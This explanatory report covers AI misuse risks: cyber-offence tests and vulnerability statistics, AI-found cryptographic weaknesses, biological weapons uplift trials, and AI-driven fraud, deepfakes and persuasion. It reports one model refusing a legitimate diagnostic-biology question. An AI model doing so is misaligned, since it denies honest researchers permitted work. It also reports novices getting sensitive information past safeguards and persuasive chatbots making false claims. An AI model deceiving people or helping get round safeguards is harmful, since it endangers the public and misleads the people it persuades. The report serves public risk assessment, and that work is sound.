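Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew a similar distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reported that the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, which should worry organisations that have no security team on duty at night.

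These tests show that part of the February assessment is out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote then that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, but the best models now can in simulated networks without human defenders. Outside the laboratory, no human attacker directed the agents that breached Hugging Face in the summer.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

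The *offence–defence balance* is the question of which side gains more when both can use a technology. The argument that AI favours attackers goes roughly as follows:

1. Attackers and defenders can use the same models to find the same flaws.
2. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as he has an exploit, but defenders are safe only after someone has written a patch and they have installed it.
3. Many defenders lack access to the best models, or the staff to act on what the models find.
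4. Therefore attackers will gain more, at least for a while.

There is good evidence that different people using different models will find the same flaws. In August 2026, researchers using an OpenAI model found two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. A second team found them days later with a Google model, according to the newsletter post *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026). Anthropic now assumes such rediscovery is likely. From January 2027, it will give software makers 30 days, down from 90, to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

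But the same ability isn't always equally useful to attackers and defenders. A company can search its own private code, and Bengio and colleagues note that success at analysing source code doesn't reliably carry over to targets whose code is hidden. A company can also search a program before releasing it and remove flaws before attackers can exploit them. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for flaws in a test copy of their research platform. AISI found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

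Besides fixing flaws one at a time, defenders can make less of their code reachable by strangers. Anthropic has argued for this approach because it protects them even from flaws that nobody has found. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes the case of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access. After a report from Anthropic, its maintainers put about 20% of the code out of reach of users who had not logged in.

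Before a patch protects anyone, a maintainer has to confirm the flaw, fix it without breaking something else, and release the new version, and then every user has to install it. Meanwhile, attackers are getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). Someone tried to exploit a flaw in a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after it appeared in the US database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for that controller months earlier, so its owners could not have protected themselves by patching faster.

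Many personal devices run software that no longer gets security fixes by default. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that about 41% of Windows desktop web traffic in India in September came from Windows 10, which now gets security fixes only if users enrol in an extended update programme. About one in five Android devices browsing the web runs a version that no longer gets critical system fixes from Google.

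Access to models is also unequal, though this can favour defenders at first. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Mythos Preview, which gave them a head start over attackers who had no comparable model. Nearly everyone else who has to defend a network was left out, and the UN Panel noted that these capabilities are spread unevenly across the world economy.

The head start may be short. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. AISI expects that in 2027 open-weight models may reach the abilities it saw in the Zero Energy test. Attackers will be able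 to run those models without safeguards or monitoring. Hospitals and power companies could run them too, but they need to know that a security tool is reliable before they connect it to critical equipment, while attackers can tolerate one that often fails.

Whether attackers gain more therefore depends on whether defenders install patches before their head start ends. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a water company's software in January. The software maker releases a patch in March, and the water company installs it in October. If an open-weight model can find the same flaw by June, the company is exposed to anyone with that model for four months. If the company had installed the patch in April, the two models together would have made it safer. The argument that AI favours attackers is strongest where patching is slow, and it doesn't establish that AI favours them everywhere.

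### What the late-2026 figures show

Organisations that track software flaws give each published flaw a number, called a CVE. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that another count, by CVE.ICU, reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Many of these flaws had existed for years, and publication often means that a fix is available, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that software has become worse.

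It is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to AI. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to AI-assisted searching. Yet in the first half of the year, his company found only 1,061 flaws whose records credited AI. Researchers don't have to say what tools they used, so the true number is probably much higher.

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, a share that VulnCheck has found to be stable. At that share, if the number of published flaws doubles, the number exploited also doubles, from roughly 670 to roughly 1,400. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones this year. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a separate and much shorter list. It had confirmed 283 exploited flaws in 2026 by the autumn, up from 245 in all of 2025. By CISA's count, exploitation has grown far more slowly than discovery.

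Both lists will probably grow, because evidence of an attack often emerges months later and attackers have had little time to exploit many of the flaws from the autumn. The lists also give every exploited flaw the same weight, whether it led to one failed attempt or a national emergency.

The data on AI-found flaws so far suggest the same. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. However, *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with 22 in August, according to Google figures cited in *Examine Your Assumptions*. The numbers are small, but faster patching can't help against a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

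Anthropic's public ledger for Project Glasswing, which offers the company's models to people who search for software flaws, shows what happens to flaws after a model finds them. On 2 November, 217 flaws were marked as fixed, and another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the reported flaws were therefore marked as fixed. In September, the figures were 202 fixed and 2,096 waiting for a fix, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The number waiting for a fix had more than doubled in about two months, while the number marked as fixed had risen by 15.

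These figures are easy to misread because Anthropic also publishes a much larger number. Its dashboard listed 37,966 *candidates*, possible flaws that a model had flagged. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026). The 217 fixes are less than 1% of all the candidates, but most of those candidates had never reached anyone who could fix them.

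The ledger probably understates the repairs as well. By the end of November, Anthropic had reported 629 findings as patched, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Firefox alone had 423 security fixes in April, so the ledger clearly omits some of the repairs that AI has helped people make.

Most of the delay comes from work done by people. Anthropic said in October that its capacity to check findings by hand was the bottleneck, and it has begun letting maintainers scan their own projects and sort through the results. This moves the work to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) strongly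 criticises the programme for this reason. It also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credited to Anthropic.

Large companies are coping better. Google released 3,686 security fixes for the desktop version of Chrome between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025. So the gap between finding flaws and fixing them is widest for free software with few maintainers. Much of that software is built into the products of companies that could afford to help.

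These figures are not evidence of a wave of attacks, although AI-assisted attackers have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. They are not evidence that defenders are winning either, because reporting a flaw protects nobody until it is patched. The Safety Report's decision to give no verdict still looks right. Since February, it has become clearer that finding flaws now takes few resources, and that defenders' success depends mainly on how quickly people can check reported flaws, fix them and update their software.

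### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages, payments and passwords secret, and lets a computer check that a message or software update is genuine. The companies did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

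These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, unlike the flaws in the Mythos case study. Mozilla can correct a mistake in Firefox, and the mistake affects only that product, but a weakness in a cryptographic method can affect every product that uses the method, even if the programmers made no mistakes. The remedy is to switch to another method, which large organisations normally plan over years. Switching doesn't protect old secrets if someone has already copied the encrypted files and later learns to read them.

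The US standards agency, NIST, has already published replacements, called *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. They rely on different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to them several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Nobody has named the weak algorithms, so a hospital or bank can't prioritize replacing the systems that use them.

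The US government's warnings on 2 December differed in tone. In a joint notice, three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), in a notice of its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). These assessments could both be true, because a weakness that is no danger to someone paying a bill this week may be very serious for a government that needs to keep a secret for 30 years.

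Neither body's main report had assessed this capability. The UN Panel's case study is about flaws in software. In February, Bengio and colleagues gave breaking encryption as an example of a task AI systems could not do, because they lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed. That was a fair description of the models they had evidence on, but it was out of date in less than a year.

The discovery also raises an unusually sharp dual-use problem, since researchers have to look for weaknesses to know which cryptographic methods are safe. The NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two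 rival laboratories found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which supports this argument and suggests that keeping the attack methods secret will give everyone else only limited time to switch.

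## Help with biological and chemical weapons

Making a biological or chemical weapon requires obtaining materials, doing skilled work by hand, and figuring out what went wrong when an attempt fails, whereas a hacker can test a model's advice on a computer in seconds. A model can therefore answer many biology questions correctly and still add little to what its user can do. Most of the scientific disagreement is about how much it adds.

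### What uplift means

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available resources, such as a search engine. To measure it, researchers give one group a model and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, and compare how many people in each succeed.

Suppose a model scores 90% on a biology exam. Researchers ask 200 novices and 200 experts to do a harmless laboratory task, and give the model to half of each group, with these invented results:

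| | Search engine only | Search engine and model | Extra successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 6 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Experts | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 15 | 1.25 |

The exam score is 90% in both rows, so nobody could have worked out these results from it. The model improved the novices' chances by a larger ratio, but it produced five times as many extra successes among the experts. Which effect is more worrying depends on how many people in each group would try to do harm.

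A model can score high on an exam and still provide no uplift. Novices might have found the same answers with a search engine, or they might fail in the lab because they mishandle materials. A model with a lower score could provide more uplift if it explained each step better.

### The Safety Report's assessment

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that models could provide detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, including instructions and help when a procedure fails. Much of this information was already on the internet, but models could find it faster, combine it, and adapt it to the user's situation. They could also provide some *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems.

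There was much less evidence about what people could do with this help. In a trial by Anthropic, one of its own models gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models.

Researchers can't directly test whether an AI model helps people make biological or chemical weapons, because a realistic experiment could break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons, and publishing the results could help an attacker. They therefore use harmless substitute tasks, and governments keep much of the relevant data secret. Some experts also argue that novices would still struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Bengio and colleagues therefore did not estimate how much AI adds to the overall risk.

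Several developers added safeguards anyway. In 2025, OpenAI did so for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as a "precautionary approach", while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" that they were needed. Anthropic's tests hadn't shown that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for dangerous ability, but Anthropic added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that further tests would show this. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning. The new safeguards included filters that block harmful questions and answers.

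### "Could not rule out" as a finding

A developer's tests can show that a model gives novices meaningful help, show that it doesn't, or be inconclusive. A developer that says it "could not rule out" such help is reporting an inconclusive result.

Written biology tests used to give developers easy reassurance about this risk, because a model that did worse than experts was unlikely to turn a novice into an expert. That reassurance disappeared when models overtook the experts on most of these tests, as a co-author of the largest laboratory trial explained in an essay for METR (2026). But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since a model that answers written questions well may still be unable to help a novice do an expert's work.

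The finding justifies precautions if the possible harm is very large and the precautions are fairly easy to take. A doctor who can't rule out a broken wrist will splint it until the X-ray comes back, but the splint isn't evidence of a fracture. Similarly, the safeguards of 2025 don't prove that chatbots can help people build weapons. Nor are the three companies' decisions three independent confirmations, since the companies were worried by much the same kind of evidence.

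One objection is that this standard is too easy to trigger. A bad test can't rule anything out, so a developer with bad tests could justify any precaution. Failing to rule out a risk is informative only if the test had a decent chance of ruling it out. This is a good reason to demand better tests, but a weaker reason to dismiss what happened in 2025, because the developers also had evidence that their models could troubleshoot as well as experts.

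In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further and found that AI is lowering the expertise needed, which is a claim about what is happening rather than what can't be ruled out. The Panel also acknowledges that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Both can be true, because AI could make the work easier for many people without making it easy enough for any of them to succeed. But the Panel doesn't cite the studies behind its finding, and the evidence that AI lowers the expertise needed is much stronger for written tasks than for laboratory work.

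### Trials in real laboratories

The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), came out later in February, too late for the Safety Report. It randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 used only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Both groups attempted harmless tasks that represent the skills needed to produce a virus. Nobody taught them how, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

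Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The result surprised most experts, and some lowered their estimates of the risk.

The trial had too few successes to show that models are useless to novices. Active Site, the non-profit that ran it, explained in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have been ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chance of success or cuts it by three-quarters.

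The researchers planned the trial expecting about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer succeeded, and at the observed rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also found some smaller signs that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that a very large effect from mid-2025 models is unlikely.

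A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States pointed towards uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten staff members with no laboratory experience a common, harmless procedure. Three of the five who used an OpenAI model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Study staff also helped participants who got stuck. The most useful findings were about the model's mistakes. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

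### Why written tests give a different answer

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

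Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, and some participants had experience evaluating language models, so the sample is weaker than it looks. But an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 had done well. It has 322 troubleshooting questions, and its makers at SecureBio, an American non-profit, have given parts of it to about three dozen leading experts. The experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The human scores are low partly because the format requires people to pick out every correct statement from a list.

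Tests and trials give different results partly because they measure different things. A written test can't show whether someone has steady hands or notices that a sample looks wrong. People in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it.

Novices also get less out of a model than it can provide. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outperformed novices using models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a picture is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Tests written by experts in expert language don't measure whether a novice would know what to ask.

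The models were also often wrong. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task they examined begins with a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as completing this step correctly, but many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

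The explanation for the failures depends on how many people had a good plan. If 56 people had a good plan and 12 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 21%, and lack of practical skill was the main obstacle. If only 29 had a good plan, the rate was 41%, and bad planning was at least as important. Some of the people with bad plans might have failed anyway, so 41% may be too high.

Rodriguez and colleagues, who work for SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and cope better with badly written questions. They did not repeat the trial with new participants, but their explanation, that the novices got wrong advice and couldn't tell it was wrong, still seems the best so far. Better models will fix the first problem, which makes the second less important, so the 2025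 trial offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

The newest models still have weaknesses in laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them which experiment to run next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, so an expert who can supply such hints may get much more from them than a novice.

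### From laboratory skills to a weapon

Being able to complete a few laboratory tasks is far from enough to produce a weapon. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the difficult steps have to succeed one after another, and that AI substantially helps with only the first. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Making one step certain raises that chance to only about 1.6%.

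The arithmetic is right, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. If a model raised the chance of success at each step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to about 8%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with one step or helps a little with all of them. The calculation also allows only one attempt at each step, while a patient person could try again, though this would take more money and increase the chance that someone notices.

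*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that relying on people not having them is a poor security strategy. The low completion rate in the trial counts against this, since those tasks were fairly basic too. But the participants had eight weeks and no teacher, while someone with a year could take a course.

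No AI-enabled biological attack was known when Transformer published *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* in February 2026. David Manheim, a risk researcher, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources. The worry is that AI will supply the expertise. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

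All the participants in these trials were novices, and nobody knows whether novices or experts would gain more. An expert already has most of the skills, so a model that helped with the one they lack could make a real difference. METR's essay calls for trials with teams of experts, but notes that they would be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the research itself could be dangerous.

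### Biological design models

Chatbots learn mostly from text, while *biological design models* learn from biological data, such as gene sequences and protein shapes, and can propose new ones. A chatbot mainly makes existing knowledge easier to use, but a design model may produce something nobody has made before.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times. These viruses can't infect people. Bengio and colleagues described the work as the first AI design of an entire genome, and noted that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than the natural versions. But many designs fail, and someone with skill and equipment has to build and test each one.

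For this reason, design models on their own probably help experts more than novices. That may change as developers connect them to chatbots, so people can ask for a design in ordinary language. There is little research on how much easier this makes them to use.

A survey of 375 of these tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Another study rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools. This overlap is to be expected, because the study counted accessibility as part of the potential for misuse.

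Developers have tested their models less for chemical risks than for biological ones. One reason to put biology first is that a disease, unlike a chemical weapon, can spread from person to person. But researchers once took a tool for making molecules less toxic and easily adapted it to make them more toxic, which shows that the problem isn't limited to biology.

### Treaty, health and scientific bodies

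Other official bodies have been more cautious about drawing conclusions. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine in March 2025, found that AI tools could design fairly simple structures such as molecules, but that none could design a new virus from scratch, partly because suitable data was lacking. Within a year, the work on AI-designed bacterial viruses had made that finding look dated, although those designs were modified versions of a known virus.

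The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, has a working group on AI under its Scientific Advisory Board. In its 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences, the World Health Organization asks governments, funders and laboratories to manage research that could be misused. The framework came out shortly before ChatGPT, so it is more useful as a set of principles than as a guide to what models can do.

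### Medicines and vaccines

The same abilities are valuable in medicine. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers have used them, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so a chemist who knows its shape can look for a molecule that fits. Vaccine designers can use the shape of a virus's proteins to choose which part the immune system should learn to recognise. The Panel credits AlphaFold with speeding up both kinds of work, as well as research on antibiotic resistance.

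Newer tools work in the other direction. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo proposes new proteins. Many such designs fail, but testing them is much faster than designing proteins by hand. AI "co-scientists" have also proposed hypotheses that matched findings scientists had not yet published. Doctors might one day even use the viruses that infect bacteria to treat infections that antibiotics can't cure.

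Some of the evidence for benefits needs as much care as the evidence for risks. The Panel's summary says that automated laboratories have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold, but its main text describes a tenfold increase in data throughput, which may not speed up discovery by the same amount. Similarly, the figure of 200 million predicted structures doesn't show how many medicines will result, and a promising drug still has to go through years of trials in people.

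The need for physical work limits AI's benefits too. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reported that in a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and only 1% in the laboratory. If models become much better at guiding laboratory work, drug companies will benefit, but the 2025 trial will become even less reassuring.

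Precautions can also hinder legitimate research. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) compared how several models responded to a question about a technique that helps laboratories detect infections in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered, and an expert graded two of the open-weight models above Opus 5. The comparison used only one question, written by the same expert who graded the answers. But if an open model will answer the same question, a refusal inconveniences honest researchers and does little to slow anyone else.

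Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in autumn 2026, is meant both to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

Other defences don't depend on the AI model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences whichever model the customer used, and no chatbot has to judge whether a biologist is telling the truth. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in November, according to headlines collected by Homeland Security News Wire. Bengio and colleagues also list better disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, all of which would help against natural outbreaks too.

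## Fraud, fabricated media and persuasion

Deceiving someone with AI takes far less skill than making a weapon with it, and requires no laboratory and often no frontier model. The Safety Report still covers fraud, fabricated media and manipulation because it classifies malicious use by intent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also lists fraud, disinformation and *social engineering* (tricking people into handing over money, passwords or access) among the ways novices might misuse AI. But the panel discusses persuasion mostly in its chapter on democracy, where it blames the design of chatbots and social media platforms as much as the people who abuse them.

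### What better models add

A more capable model can research a victim and write them a personal message, keep a conversation going for as long as they reply, and perhaps, as an agent, run a whole campaign with little supervision. The evidence is strongest for conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and found that a chat with GPT-4.5 shifted political opinions 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

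Personal targeting mattered much less. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Targeting may matter more in fraud, which neither study tested, because a scammer impersonating someone's employer has to know who that employer is.

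The UN Panel warns that AI agents could infiltrate online communities and fabricate agreement around the clock, but it doesn't describe a campaign that agents have run by themselves.

### Fraud and deepfakes

A *deepfake* is a fabricated image, video or recording that makes a real person appear to say or do something. Bengio and colleagues found that deepfakes had become harder to recognise. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, people mistook GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after chatting with it for five minutes. Fakes that combined video, sound and text were easier to spot.

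Criminals have used AI tools for scams, blackmail and identity theft, but nobody knows how often. The OECD's incident monitor has recorded many more cases involving AI-generated content since 2021, which could reflect more crime, more attention from journalists, or both. Many victims are also too embarrassed to report what happened. Even a complete count wouldn't show how much money people lost because of AI, because a fraudster who cloned a manager's voice might have succeeded with a forged email instead.

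Better data exists on sexual deepfakes. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made fake intimate images of them. The UN Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. According to one study, 96% of all deepfake videos were pornographic, so the typical victim is a private person, usually a woman or girl, rather than a politician.

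Labelling helps only a little. In one experiment, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%. Labels also can't undo the harm of a fabricated sexual image, which hurts the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have some of them talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then ask everyone again. The effect is the difference in average rating between the people who talked to the chatbot and a control group. An effect of 10 points could come from small shifts in nearly everyone's rating, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed their minds.

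In the studies that the Safety Report cites, AI was about as persuasive as people. AI-written messages on policy shifted opinion by 9 points and human-written ones by 8. AI-written propaganda shifted readers' opinions by 21.2 points, and real covert propaganda by 23. A review of 121 experiments, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found no difference between AI and human persuaders in their effects on attitudes and behaviour.

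In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had evidence that AI could match human experts at persuasion only when writing static text. In June, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than experts in written conversation, so the earlier comparisons are probably out of date.

It is harder to say when persuasion becomes manipulation. Bengio and colleagues describe *manipulation* as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and *rational persuasion* as using honest and rational arguments. Suppose a chatbot says it wants to change your mind about a tax, then gives you 20 claims, six of them false. You know what it is trying to do, but you don't understand how poor its evidence is. The definitions don't settle whether this is manipulation, and something close to it happened in some of the experiments.

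### The UN Panel's percentages

The UN Panel's main figures on persuasion come from Hackenburg and colleagues' study, or from a commentary on it, and they measure different things.

| The Panel's figure | Type | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 51% from post-training | Relative | Apparently a rise from about 6 points to about 9 in one small open-weight model |
| 27% from prompting | Relative | 10.60 points with instructions to use facts, against 8.34 with basic instructions |
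| Up to 25 points among "opposition voters" | Absolute | The estimated shift among people who initially disagreed with a policy statement |
| 15–40% of claims | Share of claims | The range, from model to model, of claims that were probably misinformation |

*Post-training* is any refinement of a model after its initial training. The most successful version here used a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This made a model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o, so an influence campaign may not need a frontier model. But the same method increased the persuasiveness of models that companies had already refined by only 0.63 points on average.

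Hackenburg and colleagues measured the two gains separately, but the Panel's statement that prompting "can add a further 27%" suggests that they compound, which would make the combined gain 92%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot using every effective method would shift opinion by 15.9 points, 69% more than the 9.4-point average across everything they tested. That comparison uses a different baseline, but it does not support a near doubling.

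"Opposition voters" is also misleading, because participants rated policies, not candidates or parties, and nobody measured their votes. The phrase seems to come from David Rand, one of the researchers, who is quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The July 2025 version of the study put this effect at 26.5 points.

*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary by Argyle (2025), gives 15–40% as the range across all the models, whereas the Panel attributes it to "optimized models". The study's fact-checkers, which were mostly AI, rated 19% of all claims as inaccurate, and 29.7% of those made with the most persuasive combination of methods.

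False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The models persuaded people by giving them a large number of claims, and they made more mistakes when they tried to produce more. A campaign that checked its chatbot's facts might therefore lose little of its influence.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial shift. If the 26.5-point shift faded at the same rate, about 10 points would remain, but this follow-up didn't cover the most persuasive combination.

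### From opinions to votes

Chatbots have a harder time persuading people about candidates than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained after a month. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

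Even the American effect is larger than the average effect of political advertising. But if 10% of voters talked to a campaign's chatbot and 3 in every 100 of them changed sides, which is a generous reading of a 3-point shift, the chatbot would move 0.3% of all votes. If only a third of the effect lasted until election day, it would move 0.1%. That could decide a very close race but not most races.

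The 10% may be optimistic too. The researchers recruited their participants, who knew they were talking to an AI as part of a study. In ordinary life, a campaign has to get people's attention first, and its opponents are competing for it. However, Hackenburg and colleagues' participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, even though they could have left after two and still been paid.

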